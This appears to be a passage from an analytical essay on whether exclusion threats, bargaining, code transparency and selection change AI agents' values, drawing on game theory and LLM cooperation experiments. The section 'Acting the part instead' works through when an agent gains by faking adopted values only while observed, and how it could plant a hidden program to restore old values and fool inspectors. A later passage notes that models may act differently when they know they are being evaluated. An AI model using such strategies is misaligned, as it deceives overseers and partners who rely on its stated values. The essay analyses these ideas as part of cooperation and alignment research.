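Scott Alexander describes the same kind of slide in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, using Gandhi as the example. He would refuse a million dollars to take a pill that turned him into an unstoppable murderer. But he would accept a million dollars to take a pill that made him only 1% less reluctant to kill, because he would still be very peaceful and could save lives by giving the money to charity. He then gets the same offer again and again.

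The original Gandhi might be happy to stop after five pills, but the decision about the sixth is made by a Gandhi with 95% of the original reluctance to kill, who sees little harm in going down to 90%. If each version accepts becoming 5% more murderous, the process ends in a massacre. Gandhi's values move away from concern for others, so gradual changes of value have no built-in tendency towards kindness.

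Alexander's remedy is a Schelling fence, an arbitrary point that an agent commits itself not to pass. Gandhi could swear an oath to take only five pills. If he doesn't trust his future self, he could hand his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. At 95% he will want to move the fence to 90%, so the commitment must hold against his own later wishes.

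A far-sighted agent in the ten-step example faces the same problem. Suppose that each version can predict what later versions will do, and that a refusal ends the offers for good. We can then work backwards:

- At α = 0.3, the agent would go all the way to 1. The seven remaining payments are worth 0.21, and by its values at that point it would lose 0.199.
- At α = 0.2, it would refuse the next step because that step leads to 1. It would receive 0.24 and lose 0.291.
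- At α = 0.1, it would take one more step, gaining 0.03 and losing 0.026, because it knows it would stop at 0.2.
- At α = 0, it would therefore refuse to start. The first step leads to 0.2, where it would have received 0.13 and lost 0.182 by its original values.

If the original agent could bind itself to stop at α = 0.1, it would accept the first payment and come out ahead by about 0.005. So in this example, an agent with foresight concedes only if it can bind itself, and then only very slightly. With these payments, only a short-sighted agent would reach α = 1.

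The group could still persuade a far-sighted agent with a larger threat. If permanent expulsion would lower the agent's utility by 1, and only full equality would prevent expulsion, the agent would agree to α = 1 immediately. Gradual steps would be unnecessary, as they were for the paperclip maximiser's first concession.

An agent that sets no limit on how far its values can change can end up working against its original goal. Imagine that a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each agrees to value both products equally. They then meet a stronger agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its values. By their mixed values, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so both agree. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, although each change seemed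 worthwhile by the values it held at the time.

The agent could have prevented this by adding a clause to its first rewrite that gave it a strong aversion to any later change its original values would reject. The clause would protect it from the third agent, but it would also limit what any future group could get from it. An agent sensible enough to add such a clause would make concessions only while they served its original selfish goal. Its partners would want a different clause, one that stops the agent from withdrawing the concern it has already promised them.

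### Acting the part instead

A capable agent might instead leave its α at 0, work out what an agent with α = 1 would do, and copy that behavior for as long as doing so serves its own interests.

Whether pretending beats a real change depends on how often the group is watching and how well it spots fakes. In the earlier example of dividing one unit, the agent loses 0.693 by its original values each time it hands over half. A pretender hands over half only when observed, so if the group observes 90% of its decisions, pretending saves it an average of 0.069 per decision compared with a real change. If expulsion would lower its utility by 2 and the group has a 5% chance per decision of finding it out, the expected loss is 0.10 and a real change is better. At 3%, the expected loss is 0.06 and pretending is slightly better.

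An agent under constant observation would gain nothing by pretending. But the group would get its half regardless of the agent's real values, so those values would matter only if the agent later became too strong to watch or expel.

Detection might be easier among machines than among people. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge points out that AI systems may be able to inspect each other's code and internal representations, and so read thoughts that a human could keep private. An agent can also change itself to make its goals easier to read. Once some agents do this, those that don't may arouse suspicion, like someone who refuses to drink a truth potion before a business deal. Agents that would rather stay as they are could therefore come under pressure to change, because they are able to.

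However, an agent could get around inspection by sincerely rewriting its values while also planting a hidden program that restores the old ones later. If an inspector asked about its intentions, the agent would answer honestly. The changed agent would not want to revert, so it would have to spend resources looking for any such programs its former self had planted. Its partners would also worry about these programs and trust it less, so it would gain less from changing its values.

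The other reply is that pretending takes effort. A pretender has to keep track of what it wants, what the group wants and who is watching, so a limited agent might do better by adopting the group's goals. This argument is strongest for a young system that can neither hide its motives well nor calculate every consequence. Even then, the system has to work out what the group's goals are, and people often don't understand their own. Pretending becomes easier as the system grows more capable. The pressure to adopt the group's goals may therefore be greatest early on, and whether it lasts depends on whether inspectors improve as fast as the agents they inspect.

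### Does competition shape values at all?

The strategy-stealing assumption is that agents with any values can copy the winning strategy. If so, competition determines what agents do but not what they want. Selfish and generous agents would all work hard, save and keep their promises, then spend their gains on different things. If the assumption were literally true, the claim about exclusion would be false, because no agent would need to care about the group to be accepted.

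The assumption can fail in ways that don't favour kindness. Carlsmith worries about agents that have "locust-like" values and care only about growth and consuming resources. An agent that also cares about beauty or preventing suffering has other uses for its resources, so it may be at a disadvantage.

Copying a strategy also requires an agent to keep its own values intact while it competes. An agent that insists on exact copies of itself has to check every successor, so it may expand more slowly than one that accepts any powerful successor. Countries that founded colonies took a similar risk that their successors would diverge from them. Many colonies broke away, but some became very influential and spread part of their founders' culture. Competition may therefore favour agents that are willing to let their values change somewhat, which would make it easier for competition to change those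 values in whatever direction it pushes.

Millidge is more optimistic, because a group that works together can outcompete individuals who fight each other. On this account, kindness, friendship and a sense of justice developed because they helped people cooperate, while anger and envy helped them punish cheaters. A society of competing AI systems might develop something similar.

According to Millidge, this requires agents with roughly equal power, opportunities for mutual gain, memories of past dealings, enough communication to form coalitions, and limited computing power. The last condition matters because rules such as "do not steal" summarise much experience of when theft backfires. An agent that could calculate the best moment to steal in every case would not need the rule. If monitoring became so good that nobody could cheat, many of the values that guard against cheating might also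 disappear.

One reader who commented on the talk disputes that useful rules can turn into real concern. The reader argues that a friendly habit, like any stored default, lasts only until the agent notices that betrayal would benefit it more, just as a child stops asking a parent for lifts after growing up. An agent with this habit may take a little longer to notice than one that recalculates every time, but the reader thinks neither is a friend. Human friendship is sturdier, in the reader's view, because evolution made people value it for its own sake.

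This is a serious problem for the claim because it distinguishes between two things that limited computing power might produce. An agent can save itself some thinking by storing "help the group" as a rule of thumb without rewriting its α, which would change the standard by which it judges the rule. Millidge's argument supports agents adopting the rule of thumb much better than it supports them rewriting α. In reply to critics, Millidge agrees that competition doesn't systematically produce goodness. It can, and did in human evolution, but cooperation among AI systems need not include humans or rest on values that humans would recognise as good.

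### Loyalty, hostility and revenge

Agents that rewrite their values for each other may leave everyone else out. Suppose two selfish agents merge, and each gives the other's goals half of its concern. They can now trust each other completely. But if a project would give each of them 1 unit of value and take 100 from an outsider, both will approve it, because neither gives the outsider's goals any weight. The outsider could demand a share of their concern only if it had something to offer or threaten them with. One comment on Millidge's talk suggests that an agent with 1% of the bargaining power might get 1% of the weight in a merged agent's goals, which implies that an agent with no bargaining power would get none.

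Humans might be in that position. People could gain some weight in AI systems' values by being useful or dangerous to those systems, but if people later became neither, the process would give them no further weight. They would then depend on the weight they had already gained, and on the agents not trading it away.

The same three conditions can also make an agent nastier. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) lists revenge among the exceptions to goal preservation and credits the idea to Carl Shulman. An agent adds a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even at a loss to itself, and reveals that desire to a potential attacker. If the attacker believes the agent would retaliate, the agent may never have to, and it is better off by its original values.

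Bargaining creates a similar temptation. Suppose two agents have to agree on how to split $100 and get nothing if they fail. An agent that rewrites its values so that it would rather get nothing than less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary partner. But if both agents do this, their demands add up to $160 and both get nothing.

An agent facing exclusion could therefore give the group's welfare a small weight, so that members have a reason to keep the agent, and at the same time add a desire for revenge on anyone who votes to expel it. Each change might serve the agent's original values. But the desire for revenge would make the group more reluctant to expel the agent, and so weaken the threat that was supposed to prompt its next concession.

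## Bargaining and contracts among AI agents

An agent that rewrites its values to please others may neglect its original goals, and its partners can't be sure the change will last. Bargaining might avoid both problems. Two selfish agents that would gain from working together could agree on a joint plan and bind themselves to it, while each still cares only about its own payoff.

### A joint plan and its weights

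Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, imagines two parties that build a machine to act for both of them. They want a policy, meaning a complete plan for what the machine does in every situation, that is Pareto optimal: no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other. Under standard assumptions, every such policy maximises a weighted sum

w × first party's expected utility + (1 − w) × second party's expected utility

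for some w between 0 and 1.

The reason is geometric. Plot each policy as a point, with the first party's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the second party's on the vertical axis. The machine can choose between any two policies at random, so every point on the line between them is also available, and the set of points has no dents. At any point on the set's upper right edge, we can draw a straight line that touches the set without cutting into it. The slope of this line gives the weights. If the parties have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and Critch's result reduces to a formula by the economist John Harsanyi.

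If both utilities are on the same scale, the machine behaves like an agent of the first party with α = (1 − w)/w. For example, w = 2/3 gives α = 1/2. The two parties still have an α of 0.

The weights don't have to increase for the parties to cooperate. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0. If the first party has weight w and the second has 1 − w, the weighted sum is 2 if both cooperate, 3w if only the first defects, and 3(1 − w) if only the second does. The machine therefore chooses cooperation for both parties at any w between 1/3 and 2/3, and giving the weaker party more weight within that range doesn't change its choice.

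Bargaining power determines w. Suppose the parties have one unit of a resource to divide, and each values a share s at ln(s). The machine then gives the first party a share equal to w. Suppose also that if the talks failed, the first party would get 0.4 and the second 0.1. Splitting the remaining 0.5 equally gives them 0.65 and 0.35, so w is 0.65.

A threat of exclusion works by making an agent's fallback worse. If the second party could reduce the first party's fallback from 0.4 to 0.1, an equal split of the gains would lower w to 0.5. Repeating the same threat would not lower w further, because the bargain already reflects it. If the first party's fallback later improved to 0.6, it could renegotiate and reduce the second party's weight to 0.25, so the concessions do not ratchet.

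Critch also points out that a policy that ignores one party completely can be Pareto optimal, so Pareto optimality alone doesn't protect a weaker party. Each party has a reason to exaggerate how well it would do without an agreement, since a better fallback gets it more weight.

When the parties have different beliefs, the weights have to change. In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each get a utility of 30 from a whole cake and 20 from half. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and a 10% chance that it will look green. Bob thinks the opposite. With equal, fixed weights, the robot would cut the cake in half. But both would prefer that Alice get the whole cake if it looks red and Bob get it if it looks green, because each then expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27 instead of 20.

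To carry out the bet, the robot multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what the robot observed. If the cake looks red, equal weights become 9 to 1 in Alice's favour. Giving her the whole cake is now worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 for cutting it in half. Critch proves that every Pareto optimal policy must shift its weights this way.

The shifts can be extreme. Suppose Alice gives each of ten successive observations a 60% chance, Bob gives each a 40% chance, and all ten occur. If their weights started equal, they are now about 58 to 1 in Alice's favor. Bob agreed to this because he expected to win, and his loss has nothing to do with how much anyone cares about him. He would now like to cancel the deal, so the machine is useful to Alice only if he can't.

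### Agents that read each other's code

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how selfish agents could bind themselves without a court or a jointly owned machine. In his setup, each player in a prisoner's dilemma submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player could gain by replacing their own.

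In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent that can't read its partner's code cooperates only if its α is at least 1/2, because cooperating lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. Now suppose both players submit this program:

*Cooperate if the other program is identical to this one. Otherwise, defect.*

Both players cooperate and get 2. A player that switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Both players have an α of 0 throughout. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this program to work published in 1984.

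This equilibrium is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that an irrelevant change to one program, such as an added comment, would make the other defect. A sturdier program, DupocBot, defects unless it finds a mathematical proof, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each needs to prove that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself.

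Löb's theorem, a result in logic, explains this cooperation. If a proof system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both copies cooperate. Each copy cooperates once it finds a proof of this, so the system can prove the "if" sentence and therefore the statement. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) adds that different proof-based programs also cooperate with each other, so the players don't have to agree on the exact code.

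Reading code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two programs that always defect are still an equilibrium. Some unequal deals are equilibria too. One player could offer to cooperate only 60% of the time, and only with a program that always cooperates in return. The other player would get 1.2 on average, which is better than the 1 from mutual defection, while the first would get 2.4. Bargaining power therefore matters here too.

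Agents may also see only part of each other's code. Suppose a cooperator recognises a defector with probability q and otherwise mistakes the defector for a copy of itself. The defector earns 3 − 2q on average, so it does worse than a cooperator only if q is above 1/2. Duclaux and colleagues model partial transparency more generally, and in their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency led to more cooperation. But their programs are far simpler than a modern language model, and it would be much harder to prove anything about a language model's behaviour.

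### When commitments fail

A binding agreement can only cover what the parties thought to include. An agent with a high enough α would also help in ways that nobody foresaw. A change of values might therefore be useful when a relationship is long and hard to predict.

A small value concession might also help when there is no practical way to pay for cooperation, because an agent that already cares about its partner doesn't need the payment. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, note that agents can't always transfer utility to each other. For instance, someone may be attached to an object that would be worth much less to anyone else, so it would be poor compensation.

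However, a change of values faces much the same obstacles as a contract, because partners must be able to check it and trust it to last. The case for changing values is therefore strongest when partners can check what an agent wants but can't specify or enforce what it should do. That seems a fairly narrow set of circumstances, although it could include many long partnerships.

### Four ways to make cooperation pay

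Tewolde and colleagues tested how well language models use such arrangements. They compared six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They prompted each model to maximise its own points.

The models played the prisoner's dilemma above and three other games. In a public goods game, three players decided whether to contribute. In a trust game, one player decided whether to invest and the other whether to share the return. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each named a price from $2 to $5, and whoever named the lower price gained at the other's expense.

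When they played only once and under no special rules, the newer models defected almost every time. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Tewolde and colleagues then added four mechanisms:

- **Repetition:** The same players meet again with an 80% chance after each round.
- **Reputation:** Players get new partners every round and see a record of what those partners did recently. A fuller version also shows how the partners' earlier partners had behaved.
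- **Mediation:** Players can let a mediator choose for them, knowing its plan in advance.
- **Contracts:** Players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

Mediation and contracts both make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, but defect for a player who delegates alone. If one player delegates, the other then gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by staying out. A contract could instead make a lone defector pay its partner 1.5. Cooperating would then earn 2 rather than 1.5 against a cooperator, and 1.5 rather than 1 against a defector.

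The models had to design these mediators and contracts themselves and vote on the proposals. The table shows their average scores, where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that score higher become more common.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
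| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation (partner's record) | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation (fuller record) | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each type of mechanism can support full cooperation between selfish players, given enough information and a high enough chance of another round. In practice, cooperation was much weaker when partners kept changing. Models even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that contracts are easier to use because they state incentives outright, whereas a model has to interpret a record of past behaviour. Tewolde also warns that the study tested only one or two versions of each mechanism.

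The poor results for reputation count against the claim about exclusion, since groups usually decide whom to exclude based on how people have behaved. But players in this study couldn't refuse a partner, so they could respond to someone's bad record only by defecting, not by excluding that player.

Contracts didn't benefit all models equally. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned an average of 1.14, more than it would have if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes overly nice. Being kind to partners who occasionally defect can lower an agent's payoff even when a contract is available.

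The mechanisms changed the models' behaviour without changing their training or instructions. The models' explanations for cooperating mostly cited their own payoff and what would be an equilibrium. This is good evidence that agents pursuing their own points can cooperate without acquiring any concern for each other. It is much weaker evidence of what the models value when nobody tells them to maximise points. Perrault and Wilder, for example, found considerable concern for others in a newer Claude model.

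In later experiments that Tewolde describes, models cooperated more with partners when told that the two tended to make similar decisions. This resembles the rule of cooperating with identical programs, but without the check that the programs are identical, which makes the rule safe. The models responded in much the same way when the similarity score was random, and they overestimated how similar they were to other models. A selfish agent could exploit this by claiming to be similar.

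The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns that today's models may cooperate in such games only because they are poor strategists, and that they may act differently when they recognise that they are being evaluated.

### Learners that care about fairness

Agents that learn from experience could benefit from concern for others even if nobody can see it. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) simulate pairs that play a repeated donation game, in which giving lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. Each learner keeps trying small changes to its strategy. A selfish learner adopts changes that raise its own payoff, while a fair-minded learner adopts changes that raise the total when the two payoffs are close and changes that narrow the gap when they are far apart.

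Only about 6% of pairs of selfish learners ended up cooperating with each other, but most pairs did when one of the two was fair-minded. If both start out defecting, their payoffs are equal, so the fair-minded learner tries to raise the total and begins to cooperate occasionally. It then finds strategies that reward its partner for cooperating, and the selfish learner starts to cooperate because doing so now gives it a higher payoff.

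The selfish learner responds only to its partner's behavior, so it doesn't need to know what its partner wants. This avoids a problem in one-off games with hidden preferences, where concern for the other player fails because that player can't detect it. In a repeated game with several possible equilibria, a learner's objective can affect which one the pair reaches.

McAvoy and colleagues then let the more successful kind of learner spread. Selfish learners won if pairs had fewer than about 20 chances to adjust their strategies. With more than about 60, fair-minded learners took over even when they started as a tiny minority. Selfish learners could still win in some games where they already tended to reach efficient outcomes by themselves.

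Here the population's values change even though each learner keeps the same objective throughout. That objective isn't a fixed α, since a fair-minded learner that falls behind will accept a change that lowers its partner's payoff, much as a spiteful agent would. Learners that cared only about the total payoff were exploited by selfish partners, while those that cared only about fairness ended up with equal but low payoffs.

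McAvoy and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people unknowingly played a prisoner's dilemma against a computer. In all versions, they would have earned the most by cooperating in every round. Their cooperation rose from about 31% to 85% against a generous program, but ended at 33% against one that kept most of the gains for itself. People may therefore refuse to make a profitable concession if they think the terms are unfair, and a group that uses exclusion would have to take this into account.

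### Generosity across generations of language models

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, applied similar selection to language models. Twelve agents, all based on the same model, played 12 rounds in which one agent could give some of its resources to another, which received twice that amount. No pair met twice, but givers could see how recipients had recently behaved. The six agents with the most resources survived, and six new ones wrote their own strategies after reading those of the survivors. The process ran for ten generations.

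Groups based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous on average, while those based on GPT-4o became less generous and those based on Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable trend. Even with Claude, cooperation rose sharply in only three of five runs. In those three, agents gave away at least 50% of their resources on average in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group's initial generosity has to be above some threshold for cooperation to grow. Five runs are too few to establish this, but a threshold would be a problem for any process that begins with very small concessions.

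The written strategy in each agent's prompt changed from one generation to the next, while the underlying model and the instruction to maximise the agent's own resources stayed the same. Selection may not explain the change, because new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read. The model may instead have tended to write more generous strategies each time.

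*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows why such a bias matters. Its agents, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved arithmetic problems, and rewritten copies of successful agents' prompts replaced those of bankrupt ones. In a comparison group, the researchers removed agents at random, so success made no difference. Accuracy in that group still rose from 38% to 67%. The rise wasn't statistically significant with only ten runs, but it is large enough to show why studies of cooperation need the same comparison.

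When Pilgrim and colleagues fined agents for wrong answers, accuracy reached 94%. When they charged agents for the amount of text they wrote, accuracy fell to 10%, because agents that wrote less also made more mistakes. None of the agents knew about the charges or received any feedback. Under the text charge, selection changed accuracy even though nobody was rewarding or penalising it, and selection could presumably raise or lower generosity in the same indirect way.

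### Training models to negotiate and persuade

Training can go further than a new prompt because it changes the model itself. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a language model by having it negotiate with a copy of itself over moral and practical dilemmas. Prompts gave the two sides opposing priorities, such as patient confidentiality and justice for an innocent prisoner. Another model scored any agreement they reached, and failure to agree earned no reward.

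During training, the rate of agreement rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds needed fell from 2.3 to 1.9. Training changed how the model negotiated, but the prompts fixed each side's priorities throughout. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement might reflect premature compromise. Since failing to agree earned nothing, training favored settling whether or not the model gave any weight to the other side's concerns.

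In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model on examples of cooperative reasoning and persuasion, then placed it in a team with four copies of the original model. The team debated and voted on whether to cooperate with another team in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The trained model raised the cooperation rate from 24.8% to 62.2%. When it could announce its vote but not argue for it, the rate was only 38%.

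The untrained members changed their votes without any change to the underlying model, so the text they had read must have persuaded them. In a group based on a different model, a member trained to argue for defection instead reduced cooperation from 62% to 13%.

Hsing and colleagues also tested whether cooperation would last without the persuaders. In teams with three trained members, cooperation fell from 100% to 82.5% after untrained models replaced them. In teams with one trained member, it fell from 92.6% to 64.3%. Both results are far above the original 24.8%, but the remaining members could see the previous round's outcome. They may have continued to cooperate because cooperation was working, and the payoffs still rewarded it when the other team also cooperated.

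Another of their experiments comes closer to testing exclusion. A hundred untrained agents had to trade sugar and spice to survive and could revise their written beliefs after each encounter. Agents with five or fewer successful trades lowered the value they placed on cooperation by 1 point on a five-point scale and raised the priority they gave self-interest by 1.32. Those with more than 20 successful trades raised the value they placed on cooperation by 0.75. If failing to find willing partners caused this difference, being shut out made agents more selfish, the opposite of what the claim predicts. But agents may instead have found fewer partners because they were selfish.

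Hsing and colleagues gave trained and untrained agents the same instructions to exploit others. The trained agents traded successfully in 91.5% of their encounters, compared with 21.6% for the untrained agents, so training can outweigh a selfish prompt. However, 85% of the trained agents avoided starvation, compared with 13% of the untrained agents, so a purely selfish agent would also have had good reason to trade as the trained agents did.

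None of these experiments tests whether language-model agents that have faced the threat of expulsion help when nobody is watching. A direct test could train some agents in groups that expel uncooperative members and others in groups that can't. Both would then face private choices like those in Perrault and Wilder's study, with no later round in which helping could benefit them. Before those choices, the researchers would have to clear the agents' memories to separate a change in the model from the effect of text it had recently read. If the threat had changed only how agents behave under observation, those trained under it should be no more generous in private than the others.
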